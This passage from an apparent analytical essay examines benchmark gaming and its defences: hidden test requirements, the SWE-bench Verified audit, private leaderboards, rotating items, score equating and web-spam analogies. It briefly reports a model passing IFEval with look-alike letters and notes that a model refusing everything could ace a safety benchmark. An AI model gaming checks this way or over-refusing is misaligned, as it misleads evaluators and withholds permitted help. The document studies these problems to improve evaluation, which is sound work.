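SpecBench is therefore good evidence that hidden checks can expose gaming, but the checks didn't prevent it. The evidence is also more about hidden test items than hidden criteria, because the specification states every requirement. The held-out tests are hidden only from the agent during a run. Zhao and colleagues have released the benchmark, and if the release includes those tests, later models may learn them, as K3.1 Pro seems to have learnt Terminal-Bench's.

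### Hidden requirements

A hidden test is fair only if it checks something the task asked for. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, gives the example of a program that reads data files. If the instructions say the program must accept every valid JSON file, an evaluator can fairly test it on an unseen JSON file. If the instructions ask for JSON and CSV, and the evaluator also tests a third format, YAML, the program fails for breaking an unstated rule.

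Unstated rules about format can hide real differences between models. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) describes a task from AutomationBench, which tests agents on office software. The agent has to enter a phone number, and the checker accepts only one format, which the prompt doesn't specify. Two Anthropic models, the small Haiku and the much stronger Fable, both score 20%. According to Heiner, Fable gets the number right 80% of the time and loses most of its marks for using a different format. These figures are for a single task, and Heiner works for Surge, a company that makes benchmarks, so has a commercial interest in criticising other benchmarks. The fault is still plausible, because the agent has to guess the format.

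He also gives an example of the opposite fault, where the checker tests less than the prompt asks for. A prompt in IFEval, an instruction-following test, asks for a story that uses the letter I no more than once. The checker counts the letter but doesn't test whether the response is a story. A model can pass by replacing each I with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Keeping the checker secret would make this trick harder to find, but a model that didn't use the trick would still get the same credit for a response that isn't a story.

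A study of TLA+, a language engineers use to describe exactly how a system should behave, shows most clearly how much unstated rules affect scores. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) examines 111 tasks from TLA+-Bench, an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers. In each task, the model reads a description in English and writes it in TLA+. An automatic checker then looks for certain parts of the answer by name, so an answer with the wrong names fails even if it describes the system correctly.

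In 78 of the 111 tasks, the checker needed at least one name that the description never gave, for a total of 333 names. A model could guess some of them, because 77 followed common habits among TLA+ users, but it would have to have learned the rest already or make them up. The earlier TLA+-Bench study found that giving models the required names raised the share of correct answers by up to 11 times.

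Bisharat and colleagues were mainly interested in memorisation. Researchers often test for it by renaming everything in a task, and if the score falls, they conclude that the model had been relying on memory. With Claude Opus 4.8, renaming lowered the score from 28% to 18%. But the checker now required random strings of letters that the model had never seen, so an answer to any of the 78 tasks would fail however good it was. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the answers by how the described system behaved and ignored the names, the score fell by only about 3 points, so the hidden names accounted for about 7 of the original 10. For GPT-5, a fall from 9% to 7% disappeared completely under the same grading.

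Unstated names also reward memorisation, because a model that has seen the original file knows the names, while one that works from the description has to guess. A benchmark gives the same advantage when it hides other requirements from the model but leaves them on the web, where some models have seen them.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark to fail in this way. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies the tests the project's programmers wrote. It isn't given those tests, but both they and the original fix are public.

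OpenAI found that many SWE-bench problems were unfair. In 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to advertise new models. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on this set and advised other companies to stop as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tests reject correct answers and that models have seen the problems in training.

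The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI looked at what was left. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair, and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention.
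- The other 5.1% had various faults.

In one problem of the first kind, from a tool called Pylint, the tests load a function named "get_annotation". This name isn't in the description, so a working repair that uses a different one fails immediately. In a problem of the second kind, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

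The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems o3 often failed, where faults should be more common. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could pass these without knowing the tests, a model that didn't know them could score at most about 84%, only 3 points above the record.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6% of the benchmark. One required a new "edit_only" setting in the web framework Django, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. It had apparently learnt this from Django's public release notes, so it could meet the hidden requirement without having seen the test.

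OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short excerpt of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the fix from the problem's number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed some, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. The published examples show that all three models had been trained on some of the problems, but they don't show how many or how much this raised each model's score.

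OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in programming ability. Its evidence doesn't fully support this, since a model could improve and also remember some answers. But with so little room left for scores to rise, a lead of a few points could easily come from remembered answers. It was reasonable to stop using the benchmark for the best models, even if it could still separate weaker ones. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its site.

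Faulty tests don't always spoil a ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found and repaired faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores for 19 agents then rose by up to 12 points, but the agents stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.96). If a fault lowers every agent's score by about the same amount, the order doesn't change. The ranking becomes less reliable when some models know the unstated rule and others don't, which is the advantage that GPT-5.2 had with Django.

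OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, at least until it had something better. When questioned in the same way, models showed fewer and milder signs of having memorised that benchmark, and none reproduced a complete repair. But OpenAI reports scores on the public part of the benchmark, which models can also learn in time. It also plans to use more tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, which is safer but much more expensive.

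### Private leaderboards

On a fully private leaderboard, the developer doesn't know the test items or the scoring details before its model is tested. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards are the main example in Truong and colleagues' paper on private benchmarks. Experts write the tests for each field, such as coding or mathematics, and Scale AI describes its methods in general terms.

SEAL also excludes models that may have been exposed to its questions. But testing a commercial model usually sends the questions to its developer, so if Scale AI applied the rule strictly, it could use a given test only once for each company. The leaderboard would then soon leave out the newest models unless Scale AI kept adding new questions.

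Outsiders can't rerun private tests, see which answers the graders rejected, or confirm that no developer saw the questions early. A fault like the one in AutomationBench could stay in a private test for years. OpenAI's engineers were able to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tests. Truong and colleagues say that Scale AI plans to bring in outside reviewers, who could look for such faults without publishing the questions.

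Scale AI also sells training data to the developers whose models it ranks. It may design both the training tasks and the test tasks, and the same people may write and judge both. Its customers' models could then score higher because they were trained on similar tasks. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this accidental tuning.

Scale AI claims that its private tests are robust against gaming. Truong and colleagues repeat the claim in their case study but offer no measurements to support it, such as how far scores fall on newly written questions.

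AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, discloses more. It measures how well AI systems resist prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal help. MLCommons publishes the hazard categories, the standard for judging answers and some practice prompts, but hides the prompts used in the official test. Each system gets one of five grades, which are too broad to reveal much about the hidden prompts.

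A developer can still train its model on the published hazards. This is an improvement if the model learns to recognise dangerous requests in general, but it may just learn to refuse more often. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of hazardous prompts, whether or not the prompts were secret. An evaluator needs to include harmless requests that look dangerous to catch this. Comparing results on the practice and hidden prompts could show whether developers have overfitted the practice set, but not whether their models refuse too much, because both sets contain the same kind of request.

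### Private content and public design

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, meaning what it measures and the evidence that it does so. Outside experts can also check the SAT, one of their examples, for bias and consistency.

NIST tests face recognition programs in a similar way. It publishes its procedures and reports how often each program wrongly matches two people or fails to match two photographs of one person. It also studies whether programs make more mistakes with some demographic groups. But it keeps the photographs secret, often even after the test ends.

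The NIST test has two advantages that few AI benchmarks share. Vendors give NIST their software, so they never receive the test photographs. NIST's criterion is also very close to what its users want. A vendor who knows that NIST counts wrong matches can do little to improve its score except make fewer of them, so NIST can safely publish the rule. There is no equally simple rule for judging an essay or medical advice, so a grader has to use signs of quality, such as length, structure or whether the answer mentions certain points, and a developer can train a model to produce these signs.

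The proposal by Truong and colleagues gives conflicting advice about whether scoring rules should be public. Their definition of private content includes the answer key, the rule for matching answers to it and the formula for combining the results. Elsewhere, they list scoring criteria as part of the public design and say that publishing how an evaluator derives its scores builds trust.

An evaluator can use *Relic*'s distinction to address this problem, publishing everything a good answer must do while keeping the particular questions and answers private. In AutomationBench, that would mean either stating the phone-number format or accepting any correct format, while keeping the number itself secret. Hiding the weights used to combine the results doesn't make any single task unfair, but readers then can't tell why one model ranks above another.

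Truong and colleagues would hide the combining formula on Chatbot Arena too, because they think a fixed, public formula encourages developers to optimise for it. This probably wouldn't help much, because a developer has to win more votes to raise its rating, whether or not it knows how the formula turns votes into ratings. Meta trained its customised Llama 4 model to please voters. Singh and colleagues' test model gained from Arena conversations, which show what people ask and what they like.

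The voters' tastes are an undisclosed criterion, since nobody has written them down, but developers learnt them from examples. If an evaluator hides its scoring rule but lets developers see many scored answers, they will probably learn that rule too, because a model can learn a rule from examples without anyone stating it.

Some people reject the compromise between openness and secrecy. Supporters of full openness say that any hidden part of a benchmark can conceal bias and favours developers with better access to the evaluator. They would deal with leaks by continually adding new tests. OpenAI's audit supports them on one point, since finding the faults in SWE-bench Verified took repeated reviews even though everyone could read the tests. Supporters of full secrecy think that models can memorise so much that any disclosure will eventually ruin a test, and that reproducing results matters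 less. The Terminal-Bench results support them, at least about publishing test scripts. But neither case justifies hiding the requirements of a task, because doing so makes scores less accurate even if nobody is gaming them.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of undisclosed criteria on gaming by developers. The TLA+ results come closest to testing a withheld rule, but they measure how much the rule lowers scores, and it was hidden only from the model. SpecBench varied what the agent could see and kept the developers' knowledge the same. SEAL and AILuminate hide their questions as well as some of their scoring, so if developers overfit to them less, it would be hard to tell which kind of secrecy was responsible.

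A direct test would change only what the developer knows about the scoring. Bisharat and colleagues' other experiment shows that researchers can control a model's training in this way. They split the 111 tasks randomly into two halves and trained one copy of a model on each, so that for any given task, one copy had practised it and the other hadn't. On tasks that the copy had not practised, renaming still lowered scores by 4.9 points with one model family and 1.3 with another. Without this comparison, they might have mistaken the difficulty of unfamiliar names for memorisation.

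To study secrecy, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same practice tasks. They would reward one copy by the exact scoring rule and the other by a judgement based only on the published requirements. They would then score both copies on new tasks by the rule, and have experts who don't know the rule grade the same answers for quality. If b is the benchmark score and q the experts' score on the same scale, the inflation that secrecy prevents is:

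(b − q, rule known) − (b − q, rule hidden)

Suppose the copy trained with the rule gets 80% on the benchmark and 62% from the experts, and the copy trained without it gets 70% and 64%. Secrecy would have reduced the inflation, which is the gap between the two scores, from 18 points to 6 and improved quality by 2 points. If the experts instead gave the second copy 55%, the inflation would fall only to 15 points, and quality would be 7 points lower because the hidden rule contained useful guidance. Repeating the training several times would show whether differences of this size were due to luck.

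The experiment would still leave out the developer's decisions. A company that doesn't know the rule might spend its money on broader improvements, as the theory predicts, or on finding out the rule. To learn which, an evaluator could tell a random half of the participating companies how it will weight the tasks, then test every company's models on abilities the benchmark doesn't cover. Companies might object to the unequal treatment, and the informed half would have to keep the weights secret.

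## Replacing and altering test items

Rotation means continually replacing or altering test items. Because a developer can only train on items that already exist, an evaluator that rotates its items can publish the old ones and still have a test that no model has memorised. New items can come from recent events, from a program that generates them, or from familiar tasks with changed requirements.

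### Items from recent events

LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) builds its questions from recent material. Its tasks include correcting typos inserted into new research abstracts, putting the sentences of a new film's plot summary back in order, and summarising a recent Guardian article within a word limit. A program scores every answer. The benchmark has about 1,000 questions, and the plan was to replace a sixth of them every month and keep the newest sixth unpublished for a month.

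LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their dates. An evaluator can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends, according to systems-analysis.ru. MathArena, run by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place.

Dated items can also reveal memorisation, as when GPT-4 solved only the older Codeforces problems. White and colleagues cite research which found that, among Codeforces problems from before their training cutoff, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Memorisation would explain both patterns, although the first could also arise if newer problems are harder, and the second if easy problems are copied more often.

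Developers can still tune a model for a test made of recent items, because next year's contest will look much like this year's and they can train the model on decades of old problems. The items' dates also help only if the developer accurately reports when its training data ends, including any data added late in training.

### Items from a program

Test makers can use a program to produce new items instead of waiting for a contest. LiveBench does this for its "zebra puzzles", in which a model uses a list of clues to work out facts such as where each person lives, what they eat or what they do. Changing the names and clues makes a memorized answer useless, but a model can still learn a method for solving all puzzles of this type.

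In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate new two-player card games with betting. The program varies the deck, the order of play, the auctions and the chances to peek at an opponent's cards, and it rejects games that last too long or favour one seat. The researchers picked 50 varied games, and twelve models played more than 40,000 matches for chips.

They then generated ten more games and, before any match began, recorded a prediction of how well each of ten models would do. The predicted and actual rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The only change was that Claude Fable 5.1 came third instead of fifth. Some of the agreement was easy to achieve, since Llama 3.3 was so far behind the other models that it would have come last in almost any game.

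This is good evidence that fresh games can replace old ones without disrupting the ranking. It is weaker evidence about gaming of the benchmark, because the games were new and developers had had little chance to tune their models to them.

If developers obtain such a program, they can generate as many practice games as they like. Shadarevian and colleagues say that a fresh game rules out a memorised solution but still lets a model use general strategic knowledge, which is what they want to measure. They also built six games outside the betting-game generator, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The combined ranking on these six correlated at 0.95 with the original ranking, compared with 0.72 for LMArena's general ranking of the same models. If a future model did well on the generated card games but badly on these six, tuning would be a likely explanation.

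### Familiar tasks with new requirements

Altering an existing task takes less work than writing a new one, and it can expose a model that repeats a remembered solution. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo made MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and updating the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames.

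According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 long tasks from scratch so that no solutions would already be online. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis now uses DeepSWE in place of SWE-bench Pro in two of its indices, which gives developers a reason to tune for it.

Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original 89 tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each model had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. Chance is unlikely to explain both falls, which would be about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors even if the repeated attempts added no information.

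Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. This is plausible, because K3.1 Pro tended to follow old Terminal-Bench rules after a task had changed. But the altered tasks may also just be harder. Both models kept about 82% of their original score, which could happen without any overfitting if the changes amounted to one extra requirement that each model met 82% of the time.

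How far scores fall also depends on the kind of change. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), users edit the code while the agent works on it. On 25 DeepSWE tasks, this lowered scores by an average of only 3.4 points across nine models. The two studies used different models and changes, so they don't show which changes reveal overfitting and which only make a task harder.

### A control for difficulty

The obvious control is a model finished before DeepSWE existed. *TestJack* (2026) dates the code for version 1.0 to June 1, 2026. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro competed in the GENSTRAT tournament in April and May, so their original versions can't have trained on the published tasks. If these models also keep about 82% of their scores on the altered tasks, those tasks are probably just harder. If they keep 97%, the newer models have probably adapted to the original tasks.

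The control models must be good enough to solve a fair number of the original tasks. *RealSWE* (2026), which rewrites coding tasks as realistic user requests, considered using DeepSWE and found only 19 suitable tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro-preview, the best of four models it had compared, solved none of the 19 in their original form, so rewriting them could not have lowered its score.

People could also try both versions, as they did for GSM1k. A better method would be to write two versions of every task at the start and toss a coin to decide which one to publish. The published versions would then be no harder or easier, on average, than the unpublished ones. If later models did better on the published versions, it would probably be because developers had seen them.

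### Why new items don't stop tuning

Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question, whatever the format. Practice with a benchmark's format raises this to 68% for questions in that format, and the model has also memorised a fifth of the benchmark's items. Its score is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 68, or 74.4%. Replacing all the items lowers the score to 68%, which is still 8 points above 60% because the new items have the same format.

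Writing new questions therefore doesn't change a developer's reason to practise for them if the developer expects the same kinds of question next month. Truong and colleagues distinguish between benchmarks that keep drawing on the same mix of tasks and those that extend the mix to neglected abilities. In their model, only the second kind can correct the developer's incentives.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied a benchmark whose mix of items does change. Their model ignores memorisation, because it measures a model's error over all possible items instead of a limited sample. It therefore shows what problems would remain even if evaluators had an endless supply of fresh items. Each round has three steps:

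1. Developers train a model whose error on the current mix is at most ε.
2. People find the items that the model gets wrong.
3. The evaluator adds these failures to the mix for the next round.

This works well at first. Suppose ε is 1%. The second model trains on a mix that is half original items and half failures of the first model. Its average error is at most 1%, so its error on either half is at most 2%. It therefore repeats at most 2% of the first model's mistakes, which is 0.02% of all items. The third model's mix has three equal parts, so its error on each part is at most 3%. It repeats the first model's mistakes on at most 0.03% of all items and the second's on at most 0.06%. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens on at most 0.11% of all items.

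Progress can stop after three rounds. As the mix gains more parts, a model with a fixed overall error can do badly on some of them, including items that earlier models got right. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases further rounds never bring the error below the order of ε². Running several such benchmarks and combining the results can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but this is much harder to organise.

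An evaluator who keeps adding items that models fail will gradually fill the benchmark with items whose answer keys are wrong. If a model really fails 1% of the items and the answer key is wrong for another 2%, two thirds of its apparent failures are faulty items. LiveBench could have a milder version of this problem, because it gives priority to replacing its oldest and easiest tasks. A task that looks hard because some of its answers are wrong may stay longer than it should.

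In this theory, the items also serve as training data, and developers work together towards one good model. Rival companies on a leaderboard behave differently, but they too get good at whatever mix of items they currently face, as the theory assumes. They can specialise in the mix if the evaluator never changes it, but if the evaluator only adds items that current models fail, the test can stop reflecting what ordinary users need.

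### Writing and checking new items

Benchmarks of real work tasks are expensive to write and update, so *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) uses language models to write the exams. In *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a language model adapts popular video games and people suggest corrections, which takes about 30 minutes per game. Ying and colleagues published 10 of their 100 games and kept the rest private, so their benchmark combines rotation with a hidden test set.

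Generated items still need checking. The GENSTRAT program accepted only 2,000 of the 12,351 games it generated. Later checks found that the rulebooks of 34 of the 50 chosen games had wording faults, such as not mentioning that a prize card is random. When Shadarevian and colleagues replayed a sample of matches with corrected rules, the models stayed in the same broad tiers. Both players had read the same faulty rules, so neither had an advantage. In a benchmark that compares each answer with a key, however, a faulty question can lower some models' scores more than others'.

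A small batch of new items also gives a noisy score. If LiveBench ranked models only on its unpublished sixth, about 167 questions, a score of 65% would have a standard error of 3.7 points. A gap between two models near that score would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant, compared with 4 points on all 1,000 questions. The AIME, an American mathematics contest and a popular source of questions for AI tests, has only 30 problems a year, so a score of 70% has a standard error of 8.4 points. Running a model several times on each problem reduces the random variation in its score, but the problems may still happen to suit that model.

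The evaluator can reduce the noise by keeping some older items, as LiveBench does, but developers have had more time to train on those.

### Keeping scores comparable

Rotating test items can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. If an evaluator replaces the easiest sixth of a benchmark, on which a model scores 90%, with questions on which it scores 50%, the model's overall score falls by 6.7 points.

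The safest solution is to test every model again. White and colleagues planned to keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and run them on about 200 questions a month, which comes to 10,000 answers a month. That is affordable for short questions, but running 50 models four times on each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks would take 22,600 attempts, each a long programming job. Companies also withdraw old models, which makes some comparisons impossible.

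The alternative is score equating, which converts scores from one version of a test to the scale of another. One method uses models that have taken both versions. If M is the average score of these models on a version and s is the standard deviation, a new score y converts to:

x = M(old) + ( s(old)/s(new) ) × ( y − M(new) )

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on two versions of a coding benchmark. From the older version to the newer one, the average fell from 50.0% to 31.9% and the range of scores roughly tripled. The formula for converting a newer score y to an older score x is therefore x = 50.0 + 0.34 × (y − 31.9).

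| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 converted to the 1.1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 53.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 47.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 48.1 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 47.4 |

Suppose a seventh model takes only the new version and scores 38%. Its converted score is 52.1%, just below the two leaders. Adding the average fall of 18.1 points instead would give it 56.1%. That is more than Opus 5.5 scored on the old version, even though Opus beats the seventh model by 7.5 points on the new one.

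The formula works only for models similar to these six. It would convert a score of zero on the new version to 39% on the old one. It also works badly for SWE-2, which fell from third place to last. The fall could be due to luck, overfitting on the old version, or real differences between the two tests. Strictly speaking, equating requires two tests of the same thing, but Cognition made the new version more demanding on purpose, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average.

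Converting scores between versions of a benchmark is often roughly accurate, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension of general capability explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. But if the models used for the conversion had overfitted the old version, their scores on it would be too high, and so would the converted score of every new model that hadn't overfitted.

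### How often live benchmarks change

LiveBench soon fell behind its monthly update schedule. It launched in June 2024, and a version of White and colleagues' paper that includes models from late November lists only two updates. The first added 90 questions without replacing any, and the second replaced 132, less than a sixth of the total.

Later updates were also irregular. Steel.dev's undated page *General reasoning benchmark* lists April 25, 2025 as the latest release but still describes the updates as monthly. Aigazine, a small news site, reported a complete overhaul around the end of 2025, intended partly to reduce gaming. In May 2026, *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of record results, still described monthly replacement. It analyzed 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets, so the benchmark was still in use, but its description of the schedule is poor evidence that the schedule was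 being followed.

On July 10, 2026, LiveCodeBench's latest public code-generation set was still release_v6, according to systems-analysis.ru. Its newest problems date from April 2025. For a model with more recent training data, the set contains no problems from after the training cutoff, so the dates no longer protect against memorisation.

Old versions also stay in use. In June 2026, LLM Stats was still updating *LiveBench 20241125*, a leaderboard of 14 models for the November 2024 release, whose questions had probably been public for well over a year. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a software version of the benchmark, lets users choose a release date. This is useful because, as Epoch AI points out, scores are comparable only within a release. But it also lets a company quote its score on an old release that its model may have memorised, so readers have to check the date.

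### Changing a ranking rule and changing a test

Google can change its ranking rules much more easily than an evaluator can replace test items. A new rule, such as the one for nofollow links, re-ranks every page at once, whereas an evaluator has to run new items on every model.

An evaluator can come close to this if it changes only the scoring rule and has kept the models' answers. On April 14, 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, changed both the scoring and some of the games in its interactive test. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the test now compares models with the median human on each level instead of the second-best, and the maximum score for a level has risen from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline. The organisers could recalculate old scores under these rules in minutes if they had complete records of past games, but every model would have to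 play the new versions of the altered games.

Recalculating scores does not solve the problem of memorised items, however, because a model that has memorised the right answer will usually get credit under any sensible rule. Google can remove the value of a bought link by changing its rules, without waiting for anyone to make new pages, but an evaluator has to stop counting a memorised item and usually needs a new one to replace it.

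## Discounts, penalties and audits

Some defences work even if everyone knows about them. A search engine can ignore suspicious links or punish the site that benefits from them. An evaluator can stop counting suspicious results, exclude a developer, or check afterwards whether a model earned its score.

### TrustRank

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed giving PageRank's minimum score, which link farms exploit, only to trusted pages that a person has checked. In PageRank's model, the random surfer who gets bored would then jump to one of these pages instead of any page on the web. The method relies on good pages seldom linking to spam, which should keep the surfer mostly among good pages.

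Their example is a web of seven pages, where pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam:

1. The algorithm looks for pages from which a surfer can reach many others. It does this by reversing every link and calculating PageRank. Pages 2, 4 and 5 come out on top.
2. An expert inspects these three pages, approves 2 and 4, and rejects 5 as spam.
3. The two approved pages share the 0.15 that PageRank normally divides among all pages, so each gets 0.075. The other pages get nothing.
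4. The algorithm then calculates scores along the links as usual, with a damping factor of 0.85.

| Page | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 (good, approved) | 3 and 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 (good) | 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 (good, approved) | 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 5 (spam) | 6 and 7 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 6 (spam) | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 (spam) | nothing | 0.06 | 0.05 |

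Page 4, for example, gets 0.075 for being approved and 0.85 × 0.18/2 from page 2, which makes 0.15.

The method makes two mistakes here. Page 1 is good but scores zero because no other page links to it. Page 5 is spam but scores higher than page 3 because page 4 links to it. The expert has already rejected page 5, but the algorithm uses only the approvals. If page 4 removed that link, all three spam pages would score zero.

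Under TrustRank, a link farm with no links from outside would score zero, however large it was. But if the farm's target gets even one link from a page with some trust, the farm multiplies the effect of that link by 3.6, as it does under PageRank. TrustRank therefore works well against isolated farms but poorly against paid links, hacked sites and comment spam.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from AltaVista's August 2003 index. They inspected 1,250 candidates and approved 178, accepting only sites run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, government body or company. To measure the results, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each. One researcher judged these by hand. Of the 748 usable sites, 135 were spam.

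Nearly 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average. The improvement was much smaller further down the ranking. In the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so the method couldn't distinguish between them.

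A search engine could publish this algorithm safely, since knowing it doesn't give a spammer any trusted links. Publishing the list of approved sites would be riskier because it would show spammers which sites to hack or pay.

### Ignoring a link and punishing a site

TrustRank is a form of discounting, which removes what a bad link would have added to a page's score. A penalty lowers the site below where it would have ranked without the link. Google's *Unnatural links to your site* describes a discount, in which Google acts against the links but not against the site's overall ranking. An owner who doesn't control the links needn't do anything.

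Discounts are a weak deterrent. Suppose a link scheme costs $1,000 and earns $10,000 if Google misses it. If Google only ignores the links it catches, the scheme is profitable on average as long as Google catches fewer than 90% of such schemes. If Google also demotes the site, which costs the owner $40,000 in lost sales, that threshold falls to 18%.

But people can also use penalties to hurt competitors. Someone could spend $1,000 on bad links to a competitor's site, hoping that Google's penalty would cost the site $40,000 of business. Discounting bad links avoids this risk, since links that count for nothing can't hurt the site they point to.

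### Manual penalties

A manual action is a penalty that a human reviewer at Google applies to a site for breaking the spam policies, as happened to J.C. Penney. According to Google's *Manual actions report*, the penalty can lower the ranking of some or all of a site's pages or remove them from the results. Google notifies the owner, who can fix the problem and ask for a review, which usually takes days or weeks. Fixing only some of the affected pages doesn't lead to a partial recovery. A new owner must also fix the site, but can explain that the previous owner committed the violations.

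Google sends fewer of these notices than it used to. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sent 2.9 Million Manual Webspam Actions In 2020* reports a fall from 6 million in 2017 to 2.9 million in 2020. Google reported about 4 million for 2018 (*This year in Search Spam*, 2019) and about 4.3 million for 2019 (Google, 2020). Google says the number fell in 2020 because its algorithms had already dealt with many of the problems. The totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how often Google punished link schemes or whether the penalties deterred anyone.

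### Penguin

In April 2012 Google launched an algorithm, later known as Penguin, that demoted sites automatically. Google announced in *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) that it would lower the rankings of sites that broke its guidelines, including through link schemes. It expected ordinary users to notice a difference in about 3.1% of English searches and 5% of Polish ones, the Polish figure being higher because those results contained more spam. These figures don't measure how much the results improved. Google kept part of Penguin secret, refusing to say which signals it used.

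Google reassessed sites affected by Penguin only when it refreshed Penguin's data, so an owner who had removed every bad link still had to wait for the next refresh. Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* reported that sites hit in October 2014 had waited nearly two years.

In September 2016, Illyes announced that Google's Penguin algorithm would reassess pages continuously and would devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of the whole site. This was fairer to owners who had cleaned up their sites or had never ordered the links. It also meant that a failed link scheme did less harm to the site that tried it, although Google kept manual actions for cases its reviewers considered serious enough.

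### Bad links aimed at a rival

Site owners had complained since 2012 that competitors could use a tactic called negative SEO to get them demoted. TastyPlacement's *Infographic*, published that June, describes a marketing firm's attack on one of its own sites, which advertised pool cleaning in Houston. The firm spent $20 on tens of thousands of links in comments and forum profiles, and the site rose from third place to second for its main search term. The firm then spent another $20 on links from four spam blogs, and by the next day the site had disappeared from the first page.

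The timing suggests the blog links caused the damage. But this was one weak site without a control, only weeks after Penguin's launch, and its position was still fluctuating several days later. By contrast, Search Engine Roundtable's *Take Our Poll* reports a similar test in which a site owner pointed large numbers of spam links at an old site for ten weeks and saw no change in its ranking.

In October 2012 Google's *A new tool to disavow links* explained that site owners could defend themselves by uploading a list of links for Google to disregard, preferably after trying to get them removed. One commenter blamed 1,000 spam links for a client's traffic falling from 80,000 visitors a day to 40,000 when Penguin launched, though he had no proof. Others objected that the tool would also help spammers, who could build as many links as they liked and disown them if caught.

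Most site owners no longer need Google's disavow tool. *Disavow links to your site* recommends it only for sites that have many bad links and have received a manual action, or expect one. Google says it works hard to stop other people's actions from harming a site, but this is not a guarantee. Rappler reported on a business that blamed a competitor for a sudden jump in bad links, and noted that Google was still denying in March 2021 that such attacks work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, because a site may lose visitors after an attack for another reason.

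### Spam in search results since 2024

None of these defences has removed spam from search results. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results earned commission by linking to shops, although only a small share of product reviews on the web do this. Pages with more of these links tended to have simpler text. Google's updates reduced the spam only temporarily.

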